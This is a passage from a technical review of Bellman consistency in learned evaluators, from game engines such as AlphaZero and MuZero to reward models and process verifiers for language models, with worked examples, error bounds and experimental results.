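With λ = 0, the label is the reward plus the next search value, which is Samuel's rule with rewards added. With λ = 1, the label uses only the search value at the end of the recorded stretch of play. If the recording runs to the end of the game, the label is the total reward, as in AlphaZero. Intermediate values of λ trade the noise of final results against the errors of search.

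*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) returns to one-step lookahead labels and compares them with the final game results that AlphaZero uses as labels. Its main tests use Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, where the exact values are known, so it can measure value error directly instead of relying on match results, which also depend on the opponent. In Othello and 9×9 Go, which are too large to solve, it measures playing strength.

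The three-state game shows how much the choice of label matters. In the table, the player uses an exact depth-2 search, goes from A to C, and then sets each trained score to its label. AlphaZero's scores are averages over many such games.

| Method | Positions trained | Label | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel | Those played | Search value at the next turn | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| TDLeaf | Best leaf of each search | Search value at the next turn | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
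| TreeStrap | Every expanded position | Its value in the same tree | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| AlphaZero | Those played | Final result | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| MuZero with n = 1 | Those played | Reward plus the next search value | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

In this game, only TreeStrap removes every residual. Samuel's, AlphaZero's and MuZero's labels all give A its true value. However, B keeps its inflated score because the player never goes there, which leaves A with a residual of −0.05. TDLeaf changes nothing because successive depth-2 searches already agree.

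A learned model is another way to reach states like B. MuZero looks ahead in its model to compute labels, but trains only on situations the agent actually encountered. In *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) added training on imagined sequences, adjusting the model and evaluator together to satisfy the Bellman equation. In small random decision problems, this sped up value learning when they held the lookahead value fixed and trained the earlier prediction to match it. Adjusting both sides at once was ineffective, and adjusting only the lookahead side was harmful. With neural networks, the version that worked also made learning more efficient in Atari, Go and the puzzle game Sokoban. They kept training on real experience as well, because a model that predicts no rewards and an evaluator that scores everything zero satisfy the Bellman equation perfectly.

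### When deep search meets old scores

Choosing moves with a deep search while training on raw scores can make the evaluator worse. Efroni and colleagues analyzed a procedure that picks every move with a depth-h search, follows the resulting policy for m steps, and labels the starting state with the rewards collected plus the old raw score of the final state. KnightCap's less successful version worked in much the same way.

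With one-step search, each round of this procedure is known to shrink the largest error by a factor of at least γ, given suitable starting scores. With deeper search, they prove only that

largest new error ≤ (γᵐ + γʰ) × largest old error

The γʰ term accounts for how far the searching player can fall short of best play, and the γᵐ term accounts for the error in the old score at the end of the m steps. With γ = 0.9, h = 2 and m = 1, the factor γʰ + γᵐ is 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71, which is above 1, so the errors can grow.

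Their four-state example shows that this can really happen. For these settings, the states are as follows.

| State | Possible moves | True value | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | to s₁ for a reward of 1.9, or to s₃ for a reward of 1 | 10 | 0 |
| s₁ | stay, or go to s₂, for no reward | 0 | −10 |
| s₂ | stay for no reward | 0 | 0 |
| s₃ | stay for a reward of 1 | 10 | 0 |

The best plan from s₀ is to go to s₃ and stay there forever. The largest error in the scores is 10.

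1. A depth-2 search from s₀ values the route to s₃ at 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, since s₃'s score of 0 adds nothing at the end. The route through s₁ to s₂ is worth 1.9 + 0 = 1.9. The two are tied, so the search may choose s₁.
2. The label for s₀ is then the reward of 1.9 plus 0.9 times the old score of s₁, or 1.9 − 9 = −7.1.
3. The true value is 10, so the error at s₀ has grown from 10 to 17.1, exactly 1.71 times the old maximum.

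The search accepted s₁ because its plan continued to s₂, but the label uses the score of −10 that this plan avoided. Following the policy for more steps may not help. At s₁, leaving on the next move looks as good as leaving now, so a player who searches again at every step may stay there indefinitely. After five steps, the label still includes the −10, weighted by 0.9⁵, and the error is 14.

The repair uses values the search has already computed. While searching from s₀, the program looked one step beyond s₁ and raised the value of s₁ from −10 to 0. Using this backed-up value instead of the raw score makes the label 1.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.9, and the error falls to 8.1. Efroni and colleagues prove that with this change the factor is γʰ for any m, again given suitable starting scores. An equivalent version follows the policy for one fewer step and then adds the search value of the state it reaches.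 MuZero's Atari label has this form, though its search is only approximate.

The theorem shows that the unrepaired procedure loses its guarantee, but the procedure may still converge. In the four-state example, a second round undoes the damage. The score of s₃ has risen to 1, so the search now chooses that route, and the largest error drops to 8.1. The repaired procedure has a lower error at that point, 6.6.

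Efroni and colleagues also compared the two procedures on small grid worlds with γ = 0.97. Both converged without noise, but for searches deeper than one step, the unrepaired version needed up to about ten times as many simulator calls. The gap narrowed as m increased, as the formula predicts. When they added random errors to the labels, deeper search improved the final policy more in the repaired version than in the unrepaired one.

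Making m large also restores the guarantee, but it can take many steps: with γ = 0.99 and a depth-10 search, m has to be at least 234 before γᵐ + γʰ falls below 1. AlphaZero's labels are final game results and contain no old scores, so the γᵐ term disappears. Efroni and colleagues suggest that its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, could improve by training on search values. The reason to do so is to reduce noise, since final results already avoid the problem in the four-state example.

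The bound can also be far too pessimistic. MuZero Reanalyze adds the evaluator's raw score after only five rewards. Even if each of its 50 search passes went one level deeper than the last, the factor would be 0.997⁵ + 0.997⁵⁰, or about 1.85. Yet MuZero Reanalyze's median Atari score was 731% of the human level, compared with 431% for the best earlier system with the same amount of experience.

KnightCap's results fit the theory, as Efroni and colleagues note, but don't isolate the effect of changing the label, because TDLeaf also changed the positions the evaluator was trained on. Baxter and colleagues attribute the results to the change in positions, because the leaves of a chess search look very different from the positions that arise in games.

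The repair's guarantee also assumes that training can set each state's score separately. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies evaluators that are weighted sums of fixed features, where correcting one score changes others. It gives a counterexample in which the errors grow without limit, and suggests that lookahead may be necessary to prevent this. How close its procedure gets to best play depends on the search depth, the number of steps m, and how well the features can represent the true values.

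## Why disagreement survives training in neural networks

A neural network computes every score from the same weights, so training it to change one state's score also changes the scores of other states. As a result, there may be no weights that satisfy the Bellman equation at every state. Even if such weights exist, training may not find them.

### When two states share a score

Suppose an evaluator can't distinguish B from C in the three-state game, so it gives both the same score. Their one-step labels are 0.30 and 0.45. If both states come up equally often in training, the score with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.375. The residual is then +0.075 at B and −0.075 at C. More training can't remove both residuals, because lowering the score brings it closer to B's label but further from C's.

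The label for A is the higher of the scores for B and C, so A's score also settles at 0.375. That score equals A's one-step lookahead value, but A's two-step value is 0.45. The player has no basis for choosing between B and C unless it searches two moves deep, and it has to repeat that search every time it reaches A.

The shared score also depends on how often each state appears in the data. If C makes up 80% of the examples, the score rises to 0.42, which leaves residuals of +0.12 at B and −0.03 at C.

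If the evaluator's inputs are identical for B and C, a log of those inputs can't reveal these residuals, just as in Sutton and Barto's example with Y₁ and Y₂. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) therefore replaces the Bellman error with the Bellman risk, a related quantity that can be learned from observations.

This kind of limit is called inherent Bellman error. For any scores that a network can represent, we can compute their lookahead values and measure how far those are from the nearest scores the network can represent. The inherent Bellman error is the largest such distance, which is 0.075 at B and C. Morimura uses it in a bound on how well a second network can predict an evaluator's errors.

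Real networks rarely give two different positions identical scores, but they can come close. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a program for competitive Pokémon battles and tests its evaluators on pairs of positions. In each pair, changing one fact, such as which side is faster, turns a certain win into a certain loss. Nearly all the networks trained before mid-August separated wins from losses by only 0.05 to 0.14, and the best one by 0.20. With search, the networks still chose the right move in 11 to 14 of 14 handmade positions.

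Search also corrected the networks' scores near the end of the game. In 33 late endgames with known ranges for the correct value, 79% of the worst-calibrated network's direct scores were outside the range, but a small search gave values inside the range for every network tested.

### Positions that training rarely reaches

When training corrects a network's scores for some states, it also changes the scores of states it never visited, and no label corrects those scores if they become wrong. In a table with a separate entry for each state, unvisited states would keep their starting scores. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* notes that one-step backups improve the evaluator only on the kinds of positions in its training data. That data can miss important positions if the sample is narrow, or waste most of the training on irrelevant ones if it is broad.

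A bad score at a rare position can also affect common ones, because training uses it to compute the labels of the positions that lead to it. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) describes how errors for actions that rarely appear in the data pass backward from state to state, just as values do.

Rare patterns in Go expose such errors. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines problems in which one side must save a group of stones. Its solver proves the answer by search, which gives a check on the network's scores. In one problem, White can live with either of two first moves. The network's scores were wrong at the first two moves of both solutions and matched White's proven win only after the third. The true value was the same throughout, so at least one of those changes in score was an inconsistency.

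The network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero both scores positions and predicts good moves. These outputs can conflict because no part of its training directly compares them. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of the network favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another. In 97% of them, the network's evaluator gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the one the network chose. Most of the correct moves were sacrifices, which the network usually replaced with quiet moves. The researchers got the network to solve about 72% of these puzzles by weakening its preference for safe play.

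Small games let researchers check a network against perfect play. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, where a computer can list every position. With search, the program soon played well, but its value predictions remained inconsistent and generalized poorly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) similarly found that AlphaZero learned to play Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take turns eating parts of a rectangular grid, well but often failed to match perfect play, both in full games and in randomly sampled positions. Extra supervision during training helped substantially, especially in Chomp.

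### Labels that change during training

One-step labels come from the evaluator's own scores, which is called bootstrapping, so the labels change whenever the weights do. Programs often store and reuse labels, so they also train on labels from older networks. In the three-state game, A's first label was 0.50 and its final one is 0.45. A network that trains equally on both will score A at 0.475, which leaves a residual of +0.025 as long as the old label stays in the data.

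A much worse failure can occur when training combines bootstrapping with approximation and off-policy data, meaning data that don't match the policy being evaluated. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad. In a standard example, an evaluator has one weight, w, and scores state X at w and state Y at 2w. X leads to Y, Y leads to the end, and every reward is zero, so the correct w is 0.

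With γ = 0.99, the label for X is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. Training on only the step from X to Y raises w to match this label, which nearly doubles the next label too. Starting from w = 1, ten rounds bring w to about 926. The residual at X is −0.98w, so its magnitude grows at the same rate.

Removing any one of the three ingredients stops this growth:

- Without approximation, X and Y have separate scores, and X settles at 0.99 times Y's score.
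- Without bootstrapping, the labels are the final results, which are all 0.
- With data that also include the step from Y to the end, Y's label of 0 pulls w down. If both steps are equally common, each round multiplies w by about 0.4.

This combination can cause divergence, but doesn't always. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* trained networks on one-step labels from games in which 30% of the moves were random. None of its 20 training runs diverged in Connect Four or 7×7 Hex. The evaluators had smaller value errors than AlphaZero's, even when AlphaZero used 512 search passes per move during training.

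In matches against that version of AlphaZero, the one-step player scored −0.09 in Connect Four and 0.38 in Hex, on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to 1 (winning every game). It used at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, compared with AlphaZero's 512. When the researchers put the new evaluator into AlphaZero's search and kept AlphaZero's move predictions, the program made fewer mistakes in both games.

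Training was also stable in Othello and 9×9 Go. In both games, the one-step player was weaker than MiniZero, an AlphaZero-style program using 200 search passes per move, but the one-step player's evaluator made MiniZero stronger. So one-step training can produce an evaluator that scores positions well even where one step of lookahead isn't enough to choose good moves.

The study suggests that alternating turns may explain the stability. Taking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overestimate a position's value for the player to move. That becomes an underestimate for the opponent one move earlier, so the errors may partly cancel instead of building up. This is a hypothesis, and the study didn't test chess or full-size Go.

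Bootstrapping has caused more trouble in other settings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that larger networks diverge more often than smaller ones. It also reports that networks gradually lose effective rank during bootstrapped training, as fewer and fewer neurons contribute distinct information. This could make states such as B and C harder for the network to tell apart.

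### Choices that no single policy can make

Q-learning, a widely used bootstrapped method, gives a score to each action in each state. The label for an action is its reward plus the discounted score of the highest-scoring action in the next state. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, show that these labels can depend on a combination of action choices that no setting of the weights can produce. They call the resulting error delusional bias.

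One example has four states in a row, s₁ to s₄, with no discounting. At each state, the player can stop or continue. Continuing from s₄ ends the game with a reward of 2. Stopping at s₁ gives a reward of 0.3 and usually ends the game, but 10% of the time it also takes the player to s₄. All other actions give no reward. The best plan is to continue at every state, for a total reward of 2.

The evaluator has only two weights, a and b. The table shows how they determine the scores, first for the best policy the evaluator can represent and then for the weights Q-learning reaches. Each pair gives the score for stopping, then the score for going on.

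| State | Formulas | a = −2, b = 0.5 | a = −0.235, b = 0.279 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | b, 0.8a | 0.50, −1.60 | 0.28, −0.19 |
| s₂ | 0, 0.8a | 0, −1.60 | 0, −0.19 |
| s₃ | 0, −a | 0, 2.00 | 0, 0.24 |
| s₄ | b, −a | 0.50, 2.00 | 0.28, 0.24 |

The player goes on at s₂ only if a is positive, and at s₃ only if a is negative. No weights can make it do both, so the evaluator cannot represent the best plan. The best policy it can represent stops at s₁ and goes on at s₄, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

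Q-learning fails to find even this policy when half the training moves are random. With a = −2, going on at s₃ scores 2, so the label for going on at s₂ is also 2. This label assumes the player will go on at both states. Training raises a to fit it, but this lowers the score at s₃ that the label came from, as well as the score for going on at s₄, which was correct. The weights settle at a compromise where the player stops at both s₁ and s₄ and earns only 0.3.

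In this example, the worse policy has the smaller residuals. The better policy comes from the weights a = −2 and b = 0.5, which give going on at s₂ a score of −1.6 when its lookahead value is 2, a residual of −3.6. The worse policy comes from the weights that Q-learning reaches, whose largest residual is about −1.8, for going on at s₄. Choosing the weights whose largest residual is smaller would therefore select the worse policy.

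A bigger network can represent more combinations of choices, but any network of fixed size has some it can't represent. Lu and colleagues conclude that larger networks, more data and more computation don't solve the problem. They prove that such combinations exist, but not that the labels in a typical game will require one.

Delusional bias can also make training diverge, and it can make the wrong discount factor work better than the right one. In one example, training with γ = 0 gives a better policy than training with γ = 1, even when both policies are judged without discounting.

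*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies a related failure in training that alternates between evaluating a policy and making it greedy. Such training can fail even when the labels are complete returns from actual results and the evaluator could represent both the best policy and its values.

To solve this, Lu and colleagues store several possible values for each action, along with the choices that each value assumes. Their algorithm discards a value when no set of weights can produce all of those choices together, and it finds the best policy that the evaluator can represent. But it needs a table covering every state, which makes it impractical for large games. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) proposes an approximation that requires less computation, adding a penalty to keep the labels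 in different training batches consistent with a policy that the network can represent.

### Training a model and an evaluator to agree

Training can also penalize the disagreement itself. Farquhar and colleagues did this for an evaluator and a learned model, and the results depended on which side of the Bellman equation they let training change.

A's score and its lookahead value through B illustrate the difference. A starts at 0.60 and B at 0.50, and B's true value is 0.30. The table shows where each update would lead if it ran until the two scores agreed, with the model's predictions held fixed. The last column repeats how each update did on random decision problems, where the task was to learn the values of a random policy.

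| Update | What training changes | Final score of A | Final score of B | Effect on value learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The earlier score | 0.50 | 0.50 | Faster |
| Residual | Both sides | 0.55 | 0.55 | Ineffective |
| Reverse | The lookahead value | 0.60 | 0.60 | Harmful |

All three updates remove the residual at A, but the reverse update does so by moving B further from its true value. With a learned model, it could also remove the residual by adding a false reward of 0.10 for the move from A to B. The three updates gave more similar results in these problems when the agent chose its own actions than when it followed a random policy.

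Farquhar and colleagues then added the updates to a version of Muesli and tested it on Sokoban and five Atari games. The direct update made learning more efficient in all but one of these environments, and the reverse update helped in several. The residual update did poorly, and the researchers suspect that it pushed the model and the evaluator toward the degenerate solution in which all predicted rewards and values are zero.

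Dyna, a long-standing method that adjusts only the evaluator to match the model, worked well in the random decision problems but consistently made performance worse with neural networks.

The direct update modestly improved the median score on the full set of 57 Atari games. In 9×9 Go, it improved play both with and without search. The gains depended on imagining new sequences of actions, since replaying the actions the agent had actually taken worked considerably less well.

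Training for agreement can also spread errors. When the reward model started with large random errors, the direct update's advantage shrank faster than Dyna's. A bad reward prediction affects only the evaluator in Dyna, but with the direct update it can also damage the model's predictions of the next state, which then make the scores worse.

### Path consistency in AlphaZero

In a board game with no chance and no reward before the end, the true value stays the same as long as both sides play their best moves. Zhao, Tu and Xu (2022), in *Efficient Learning for AlphaZero via Path Consistency*, turn this into a penalty that they add to AlphaZero's usual training loss:

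loss = AlphaZero's loss + λ (v − v̄)²

Here v is the score of a position, v̄ is the average score over nearby positions on the estimated best path, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The path includes moves already played and moves that the search predicts. The penalty therefore compares each score with several earlier and later ones, while a one-step residual compares it only with the next one.

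In the three-state game, the best path goes from A to C and then to the ending. The evaluator's scores along it are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.45, which average 0.483. The penalty pulls the scores toward this average, which correctly lowers A's score but raises C's above its true value of 0.45. The penalty only makes the scores equal, so the game results used in AlphaZero's loss function have to determine their shared value.

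The resulting program, PCZero, won 94.1% of its games on a 13×13 Hex board against MoHex 2.0, the 2015 computer champion, while AlphaZero won 84.3%. Zhao and colleagues trained PCZero on only 900,000 games of self-play, about as many as a person could play in 100 years at 24 games a day. PCZero also did better than AlphaZero in Othello and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game.

PCZero fitted the results of its training games less closely than AlphaZero did, but it predicted the results of test games much better. Giving more weight to AlphaZero's ordinary value loss didn't have the same effect. AlphaZero's scores also became more path-consistent on test games as it trained, without any penalty for inconsistency.

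The penalty can be wrong when the path contains a mistake. If a player goes from A to B, the value under best play falls from 0.45 to 0.30, and training should not remove that drop. In *Generalized Weighted Path Consistency for Mastering Atari Games* (2023), Zhao, Tu and Xu give less weight to positions further along the path, because these are more likely to come after a mistake. They also add the rewards collected so far to each score, so that the method works in games that give rewards before the end.

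This version achieved a mean score of 198% of the human level on 26 Atari games after training on only about two hours of play per game. EfficientZero, a strong program based on MuZero, scored 121% with the same amount of computation and 194% with four times as much.

The 2023 paper also proves that tree search with path-consistent scores finds the best path if it runs long enough, but the proof assumes that positions on the best path score higher than the average position off it. An evaluator that gives every position the same score is perfectly path-consistent in a board game, yet it doesn't meet this condition and doesn't help the search find the best path.

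## Reward models and verifiers for language models

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and developers often train a second model to score what it writes. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer, while a verifier estimates whether an answer is correct. Some of these models also score unfinished answers, which makes them learned evaluators. We can then compare each score with the scores one step later, as we would for a chess engine.

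### Partial answers as states

The state is again the text so far, including the prompt, and an action adds the next token or, in some systems, the next sentence. Adding text has only one possible result, so all the chance comes from the language model, which picks each token with a known probability. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the Bellman equation for a fixed policy becomes

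V(text) = Σ P(token | text) × V(text + token)

The sum runs over every possible next token. In words, the score of a partial answer must equal its expected score after the next token.

As in the coin-flip example, a score can jump from one token to the next without breaking this rule, as long as the possible jumps average to zero.

Because the equation takes an average instead of a maximum, the value depends on which model finishes the answer. The same half-written proof has a higher value if a strong model continues it than if a weak one does.

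Residuals are easier to measure in text than in a robot's log because we can return to any partial answer and draw a second continuation. The double-sampling problem can therefore be solved with more compute.

### Training a reward model to score every token

Developers usually train a reward model only on its scores for complete answers. For each pair, training reduces

−log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse one)

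where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Nothing in this loss depends on the scores at earlier tokens, so those scores are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, proposes Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), which adds two penalties:

- The lookahead penalty is the squared difference between the score at each token and the score of the complete answer.
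- The smoothness penalty is the squared difference between the score at each token and the score one token later.

Both penalties treat the later score as a fixed target and adjust only the earlier one, like the direct update that worked best in the self-consistency experiments. The first corresponds to Monte Carlo training, except that the label is the reward model's own final score. The second is a one-step TD loss. Each penalty is lowest on average when the earlier score equals the expected value of its target. If training adjusted both sides of the smoothness penalty, each score would instead settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one.

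Nikulkov trained models on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, keeping a tenth for testing. Mid-answer accuracy is the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly from only the first half of each answer. The table compares ordinary training with TCRM and with ImplicitPRM, an earlier method that scores a text by how much more probable it is under a trained language model than under a reference model.

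| Base model | Final accuracy: ordinary | TCRM | ImplicitPRM | Mid-answer accuracy: ordinary | TCRM | ImplicitPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 78.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 79.8% | 52.3% | 57.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 83.0% | 52.0% | 74.3% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 93.6% | 83.4% | 60.1% | 88.7% | 79.7% |
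| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 82.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 84.4% | 51.1% | 84.7% | 79.8% |

For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, TCRM raised mid-answer accuracy from 60.1% to 88.9% and left final accuracy almost unchanged. Among the Qwen models, the gains were smaller and less regular below 14 billion parameters, and ImplicitPRM beat TCRM at mid-answer at three of those four sizes. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gain, from 51.1% to 84.7%.

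ImplicitPRM had the smoothest scores, with a mean squared change from one token to the next that rounded to 0.00 for every Qwen model, but its final accuracy at 32 billion parameters was 11 points below TCRM's. Small changes can also add up to a large gap between intermediate and final scores. A change of 0.05 has a square of 0.0025, which rounds to 0.00, but 40 such changes in the same direction move the score by 2. At 32 billion parameters, the mean squared gap between intermediate and final scores was 4.78 for ImplicitPRM and 0.34 for TCRM.

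Weighting the consistency penalties too heavily can also harm a reward model. As with path consistency, giving every text the same score would satisfy both penalties, so only the preference loss trains the model to tell good answers from bad ones. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B with the lookahead penalty alone, a weight of 0.01 gave a final accuracy of 92.7%. Raising the weight to 1 brought the intermediate scores much closer to the final ones, but final accuracy fell to 72.8%.

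### How close the scores are to expected values

Nikulkov also tested whether TCRM's scores are expected final scores. Early in an answer, the scores were too low for answers that people preferred and too high for answers they rejected. This is weak evidence that the scores are not expected final scores, because even a perfect forecaster would look too pessimistic on answers chosen for having turned out well.

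Another test measured the correlation between the current score and its remaining change, which should be zero if the score is an expected value. The correlation was positive, so high scores tended to rise further and low scores to fall further. Nikulkov concludes that the model doesn't fully use the information in the text and that its scores only approximate expectations. The error shrank as more of the answer appeared.

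The intermediate scores are still useful. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. A TCRM model trained only on the correctness of final answers scored 44.9 out of 100, slightly above ImplicitPRM's 43.2. A much larger verifier trained on step-level labels scored 78.3.

TCRM can also replace the separate evaluator in PPO, a common method for training language models with a reward model. PPO normally trains this evaluator to predict the final reward from partial answers. Using one frozen TCRM model as both reward model and evaluator cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with comparable scores on held-out prompts. This worked even though PPO changes the language model, and therefore the continuations that TCRM's scores are supposed to average over.

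### Temporal-difference training for verifiers

*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies similar training to verifiers for mathematics, treating each sentence as an action. The training target is the sum of the rewards for the next one to three steps and the verifier's score for the text reached after them. The rewards depend on whether each step is correct and how long the reasoning is, so this Bellman equation, unlike TCRM's, includes rewards for intermediate steps. Training limits the targets to between 0 and 1.

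TDRM's verifier had a mean absolute TD error of 0.174, compared with 0.281 for one trained directly on step labels. Part of this difference may come from a narrower range of scores, because TDRM gave much lower values to texts that the other verifier scored highly. TD error measured on a single continuation also includes chance variation in how the text continues, even if the verifier is consistent.

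In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the verifier picks one. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct. The MATH-500 rows use verifiers built on two base models.

| Test | N | Trained on final answers | Trained on step labels | TDRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 128 | 52.0% | 53.4% | 54.2% |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,024 | 54.8% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
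| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 42.2% | 44.4% | 43.2% |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 42.8% | 44.8% | 45.6% |
| GSM8K | 128 | 69.3% | 71.3% | 73.2% |

TDRM beat the next-best verifier by 0.8 to 2.2 points in four of the five comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report larger gains, of up to 23.7%, in tree search, where the verifier repeatedly picks among several possible next steps. TDRM's accuracy there rose as the number of options grew from 2 to 16.

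The results were worse when the verifier supplied the only reward for training a language model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27.5% on five mathematics tests, compared with 44.9% when the reward was a check of the final answer. Combining the verifier's smoother scores with that check, at weights of 0.2 and 0.8 respectively, raised the average to 47.6%.

### How small verifier errors compound

Tree search uses a verifier at every step, which gives its errors many chances to matter. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyze a common way of doing this, in which the verifier changes the probability of each next token:

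new probability of a token ∝ P(token | text) × V(text + token)

The aim is to sample complete answers in proportion to their original probability times their final score. If the final score is 1 for acceptable answers and 0 for all others, this produces only acceptable answers and keeps their relative frequencies the same. With exact values, choosing one token at a time achieves this perfectly.

Evaluating partial answers during generation can also save a lot of computation. Generating complete answers and discarding the bad ones may take a number of attempts that grows exponentially with answer length.

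The first example uses strings of H letters. The language model picks each letter from a, b and c with equal probability, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. A partial string with no c and k letters left to generate therefore has a value of (2/3)ᵏ. Generation guided by the exact values picks a and b equally often and never picks c.

Suppose the verifier's scores are 10% too high for every string ending in "a" and correct for all others. Guided generation then picks "a" with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. A string of 100 letters will contain about 52 a's instead of 50, which is hard to notice, but a string of 10,000 letters will contain about 5,238 instead of 5,000, far more than chance would explain.

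We can measure the damage by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is 0.02 for one letter, about 0.19 for 100 letters and about 0.98 for 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for an error of size ε, it grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1. Every string is still acceptable, so the error matters to someone who wants varied or representative answers but not to someone who needs only one acceptable answer.

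In the second example, the errors also lower the reward. The language model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. The target distribution favors strings with more 1s, so each digit should be a 1 about 73% of the time. The verifier gives each string the true value of that string without its last digit, so its scores are correct but one step late.

These scores are never off by more than a factor of two, but they give no guidance because the score is the same whether the digit just added is a 0 or a 1. Guided generation therefore writes 1s only half the time, however long the string is.

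Looking one step further would solve this problem. The two strings that can follow both have scores equal to the current string's true value, so its lookahead value is right even though its own score is wrong. At the last digit there is no further step, so we would use the actual reward.

### What consistency prevents

For any verifier, let κ be the largest factor by which a score is too high or too low. For guided generation with a small set of possible tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that

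distance from the target ≤ H√(2 log κ)

If the verifier also satisfies the token-level Bellman equation, the length drops out:

distance from the target ≤ √(2 log κ)

With κ = 1.0001, the first bound is 1.41 for a 100-token answer, which guarantees nothing because the distance can't exceed 1. The second bound is 0.014 for an answer of any length. When the set of tokens is too large to check each one, both bounds have a small extra term that more computation can reduce.

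The difference comes from how the probabilities multiply. Let L be the lookahead value of a text. Guided generation picks each token with probability

P(token | text) × V(text + token) / L(text)

because dividing by L makes the probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply these over a whole answer, each intermediate text contributes its score V from the step that created it and its lookahead value L from the next step. In a consistent verifier the two are equal and cancel. Only the score of the complete answer and the lookahead value of the prompt remain.

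With an inconsistent verifier, each intermediate text multiplies the final text's probability by a factor of V/L. This is a multiplicative version of the earlier result that residuals along a path sum to the value error. In the first example, the lookahead value of any unfinished acceptable string is 5% too high because it averages over a next letter that may be a. The score of a string ending in a is 10% too high, so V/L is 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. Together, these factors make a string of 100 a's about 105 times as likely as it should be.

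We can make this verifier Bellman consistent without making it accurate. Suppose we keep the 10% error on complete strings ending in a, and compute all the earlier scores by backing up from the complete strings. Every unfinished acceptable string then scores 5% too high, whether it ends in a or b, so the error no longer affects the choice between them until the last letter. The distance from the target is 0.024 regardless of the string's length.

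A consistent verifier's values are exactly correct for a slightly different problem, one with altered final scores, so their accuracy on the original problem is limited by the accuracy of those scores.

One way to guarantee consistency is to define the scores through a second language model. Each time the answer grows by a token, the score is multiplied by the ratio of that token's probability under the second model to its probability under the original one. This ratio always averages 1 over the original model's choices, so the Bellman equation holds by construction. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why such implicit verifiers worked well in earlier experiments for guiding the choice of individual tokens.

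ImplicitPRM has this form once we rescale and exponentiate its scores. Its low final accuracy in Nikulkov's tests shows that an evaluator can be consistent by design and still be worse at judging answers. TCRM's scores, by contrast, estimate an average reward, while guided generation for a reward like the share of 1s requires the average of the exponentiated reward. Even exact TCRM scores therefore wouldn't satisfy that version of the equation.

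### Backtracking without a consistent verifier

For verifiers that aren't consistent, Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. It takes a random walk over the tree of partial answers, based on a 1989 method by Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum for sampling from very large sets. At each step:

1. With probability 1/2, the walk stays where it is. This is a technical device that makes the walk settle down.
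2. Otherwise, it either deletes the last token, with a weight of V(text), or adds a token, with a weight of P(token | text) × V(text + token).
3. After a set number of steps it stops. If the text is not a complete answer, the algorithm starts again.

The weights on the possible next tokens add up to the lookahead value L. When the walk moves from a partly written answer, it therefore goes back with probability V/(V + L), where V is the answer's current score. This probability is always one half for a consistent verifier. It is higher when the residual is positive, meaning that L is lower than V.

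In the second example, where the information arrives late, the walk goes back 65% of the time after adding a 0 and 41% of the time after adding a 1. It therefore keeps the 1s, which are the good digits, for longer, even though it has no basis for choosing which digit to add.

Errors in the scores of partial answers don't change which complete answers the walk favors in the long run. We can give each link in the tree a weight equal to the original probability of the longer text times its score. The walk crosses each link equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to this weight. A complete answer has only one link, so how often the walk visits it depends on its original probability and final score. Errors in the scores of partial answers do affect how long the walk takes to settle.

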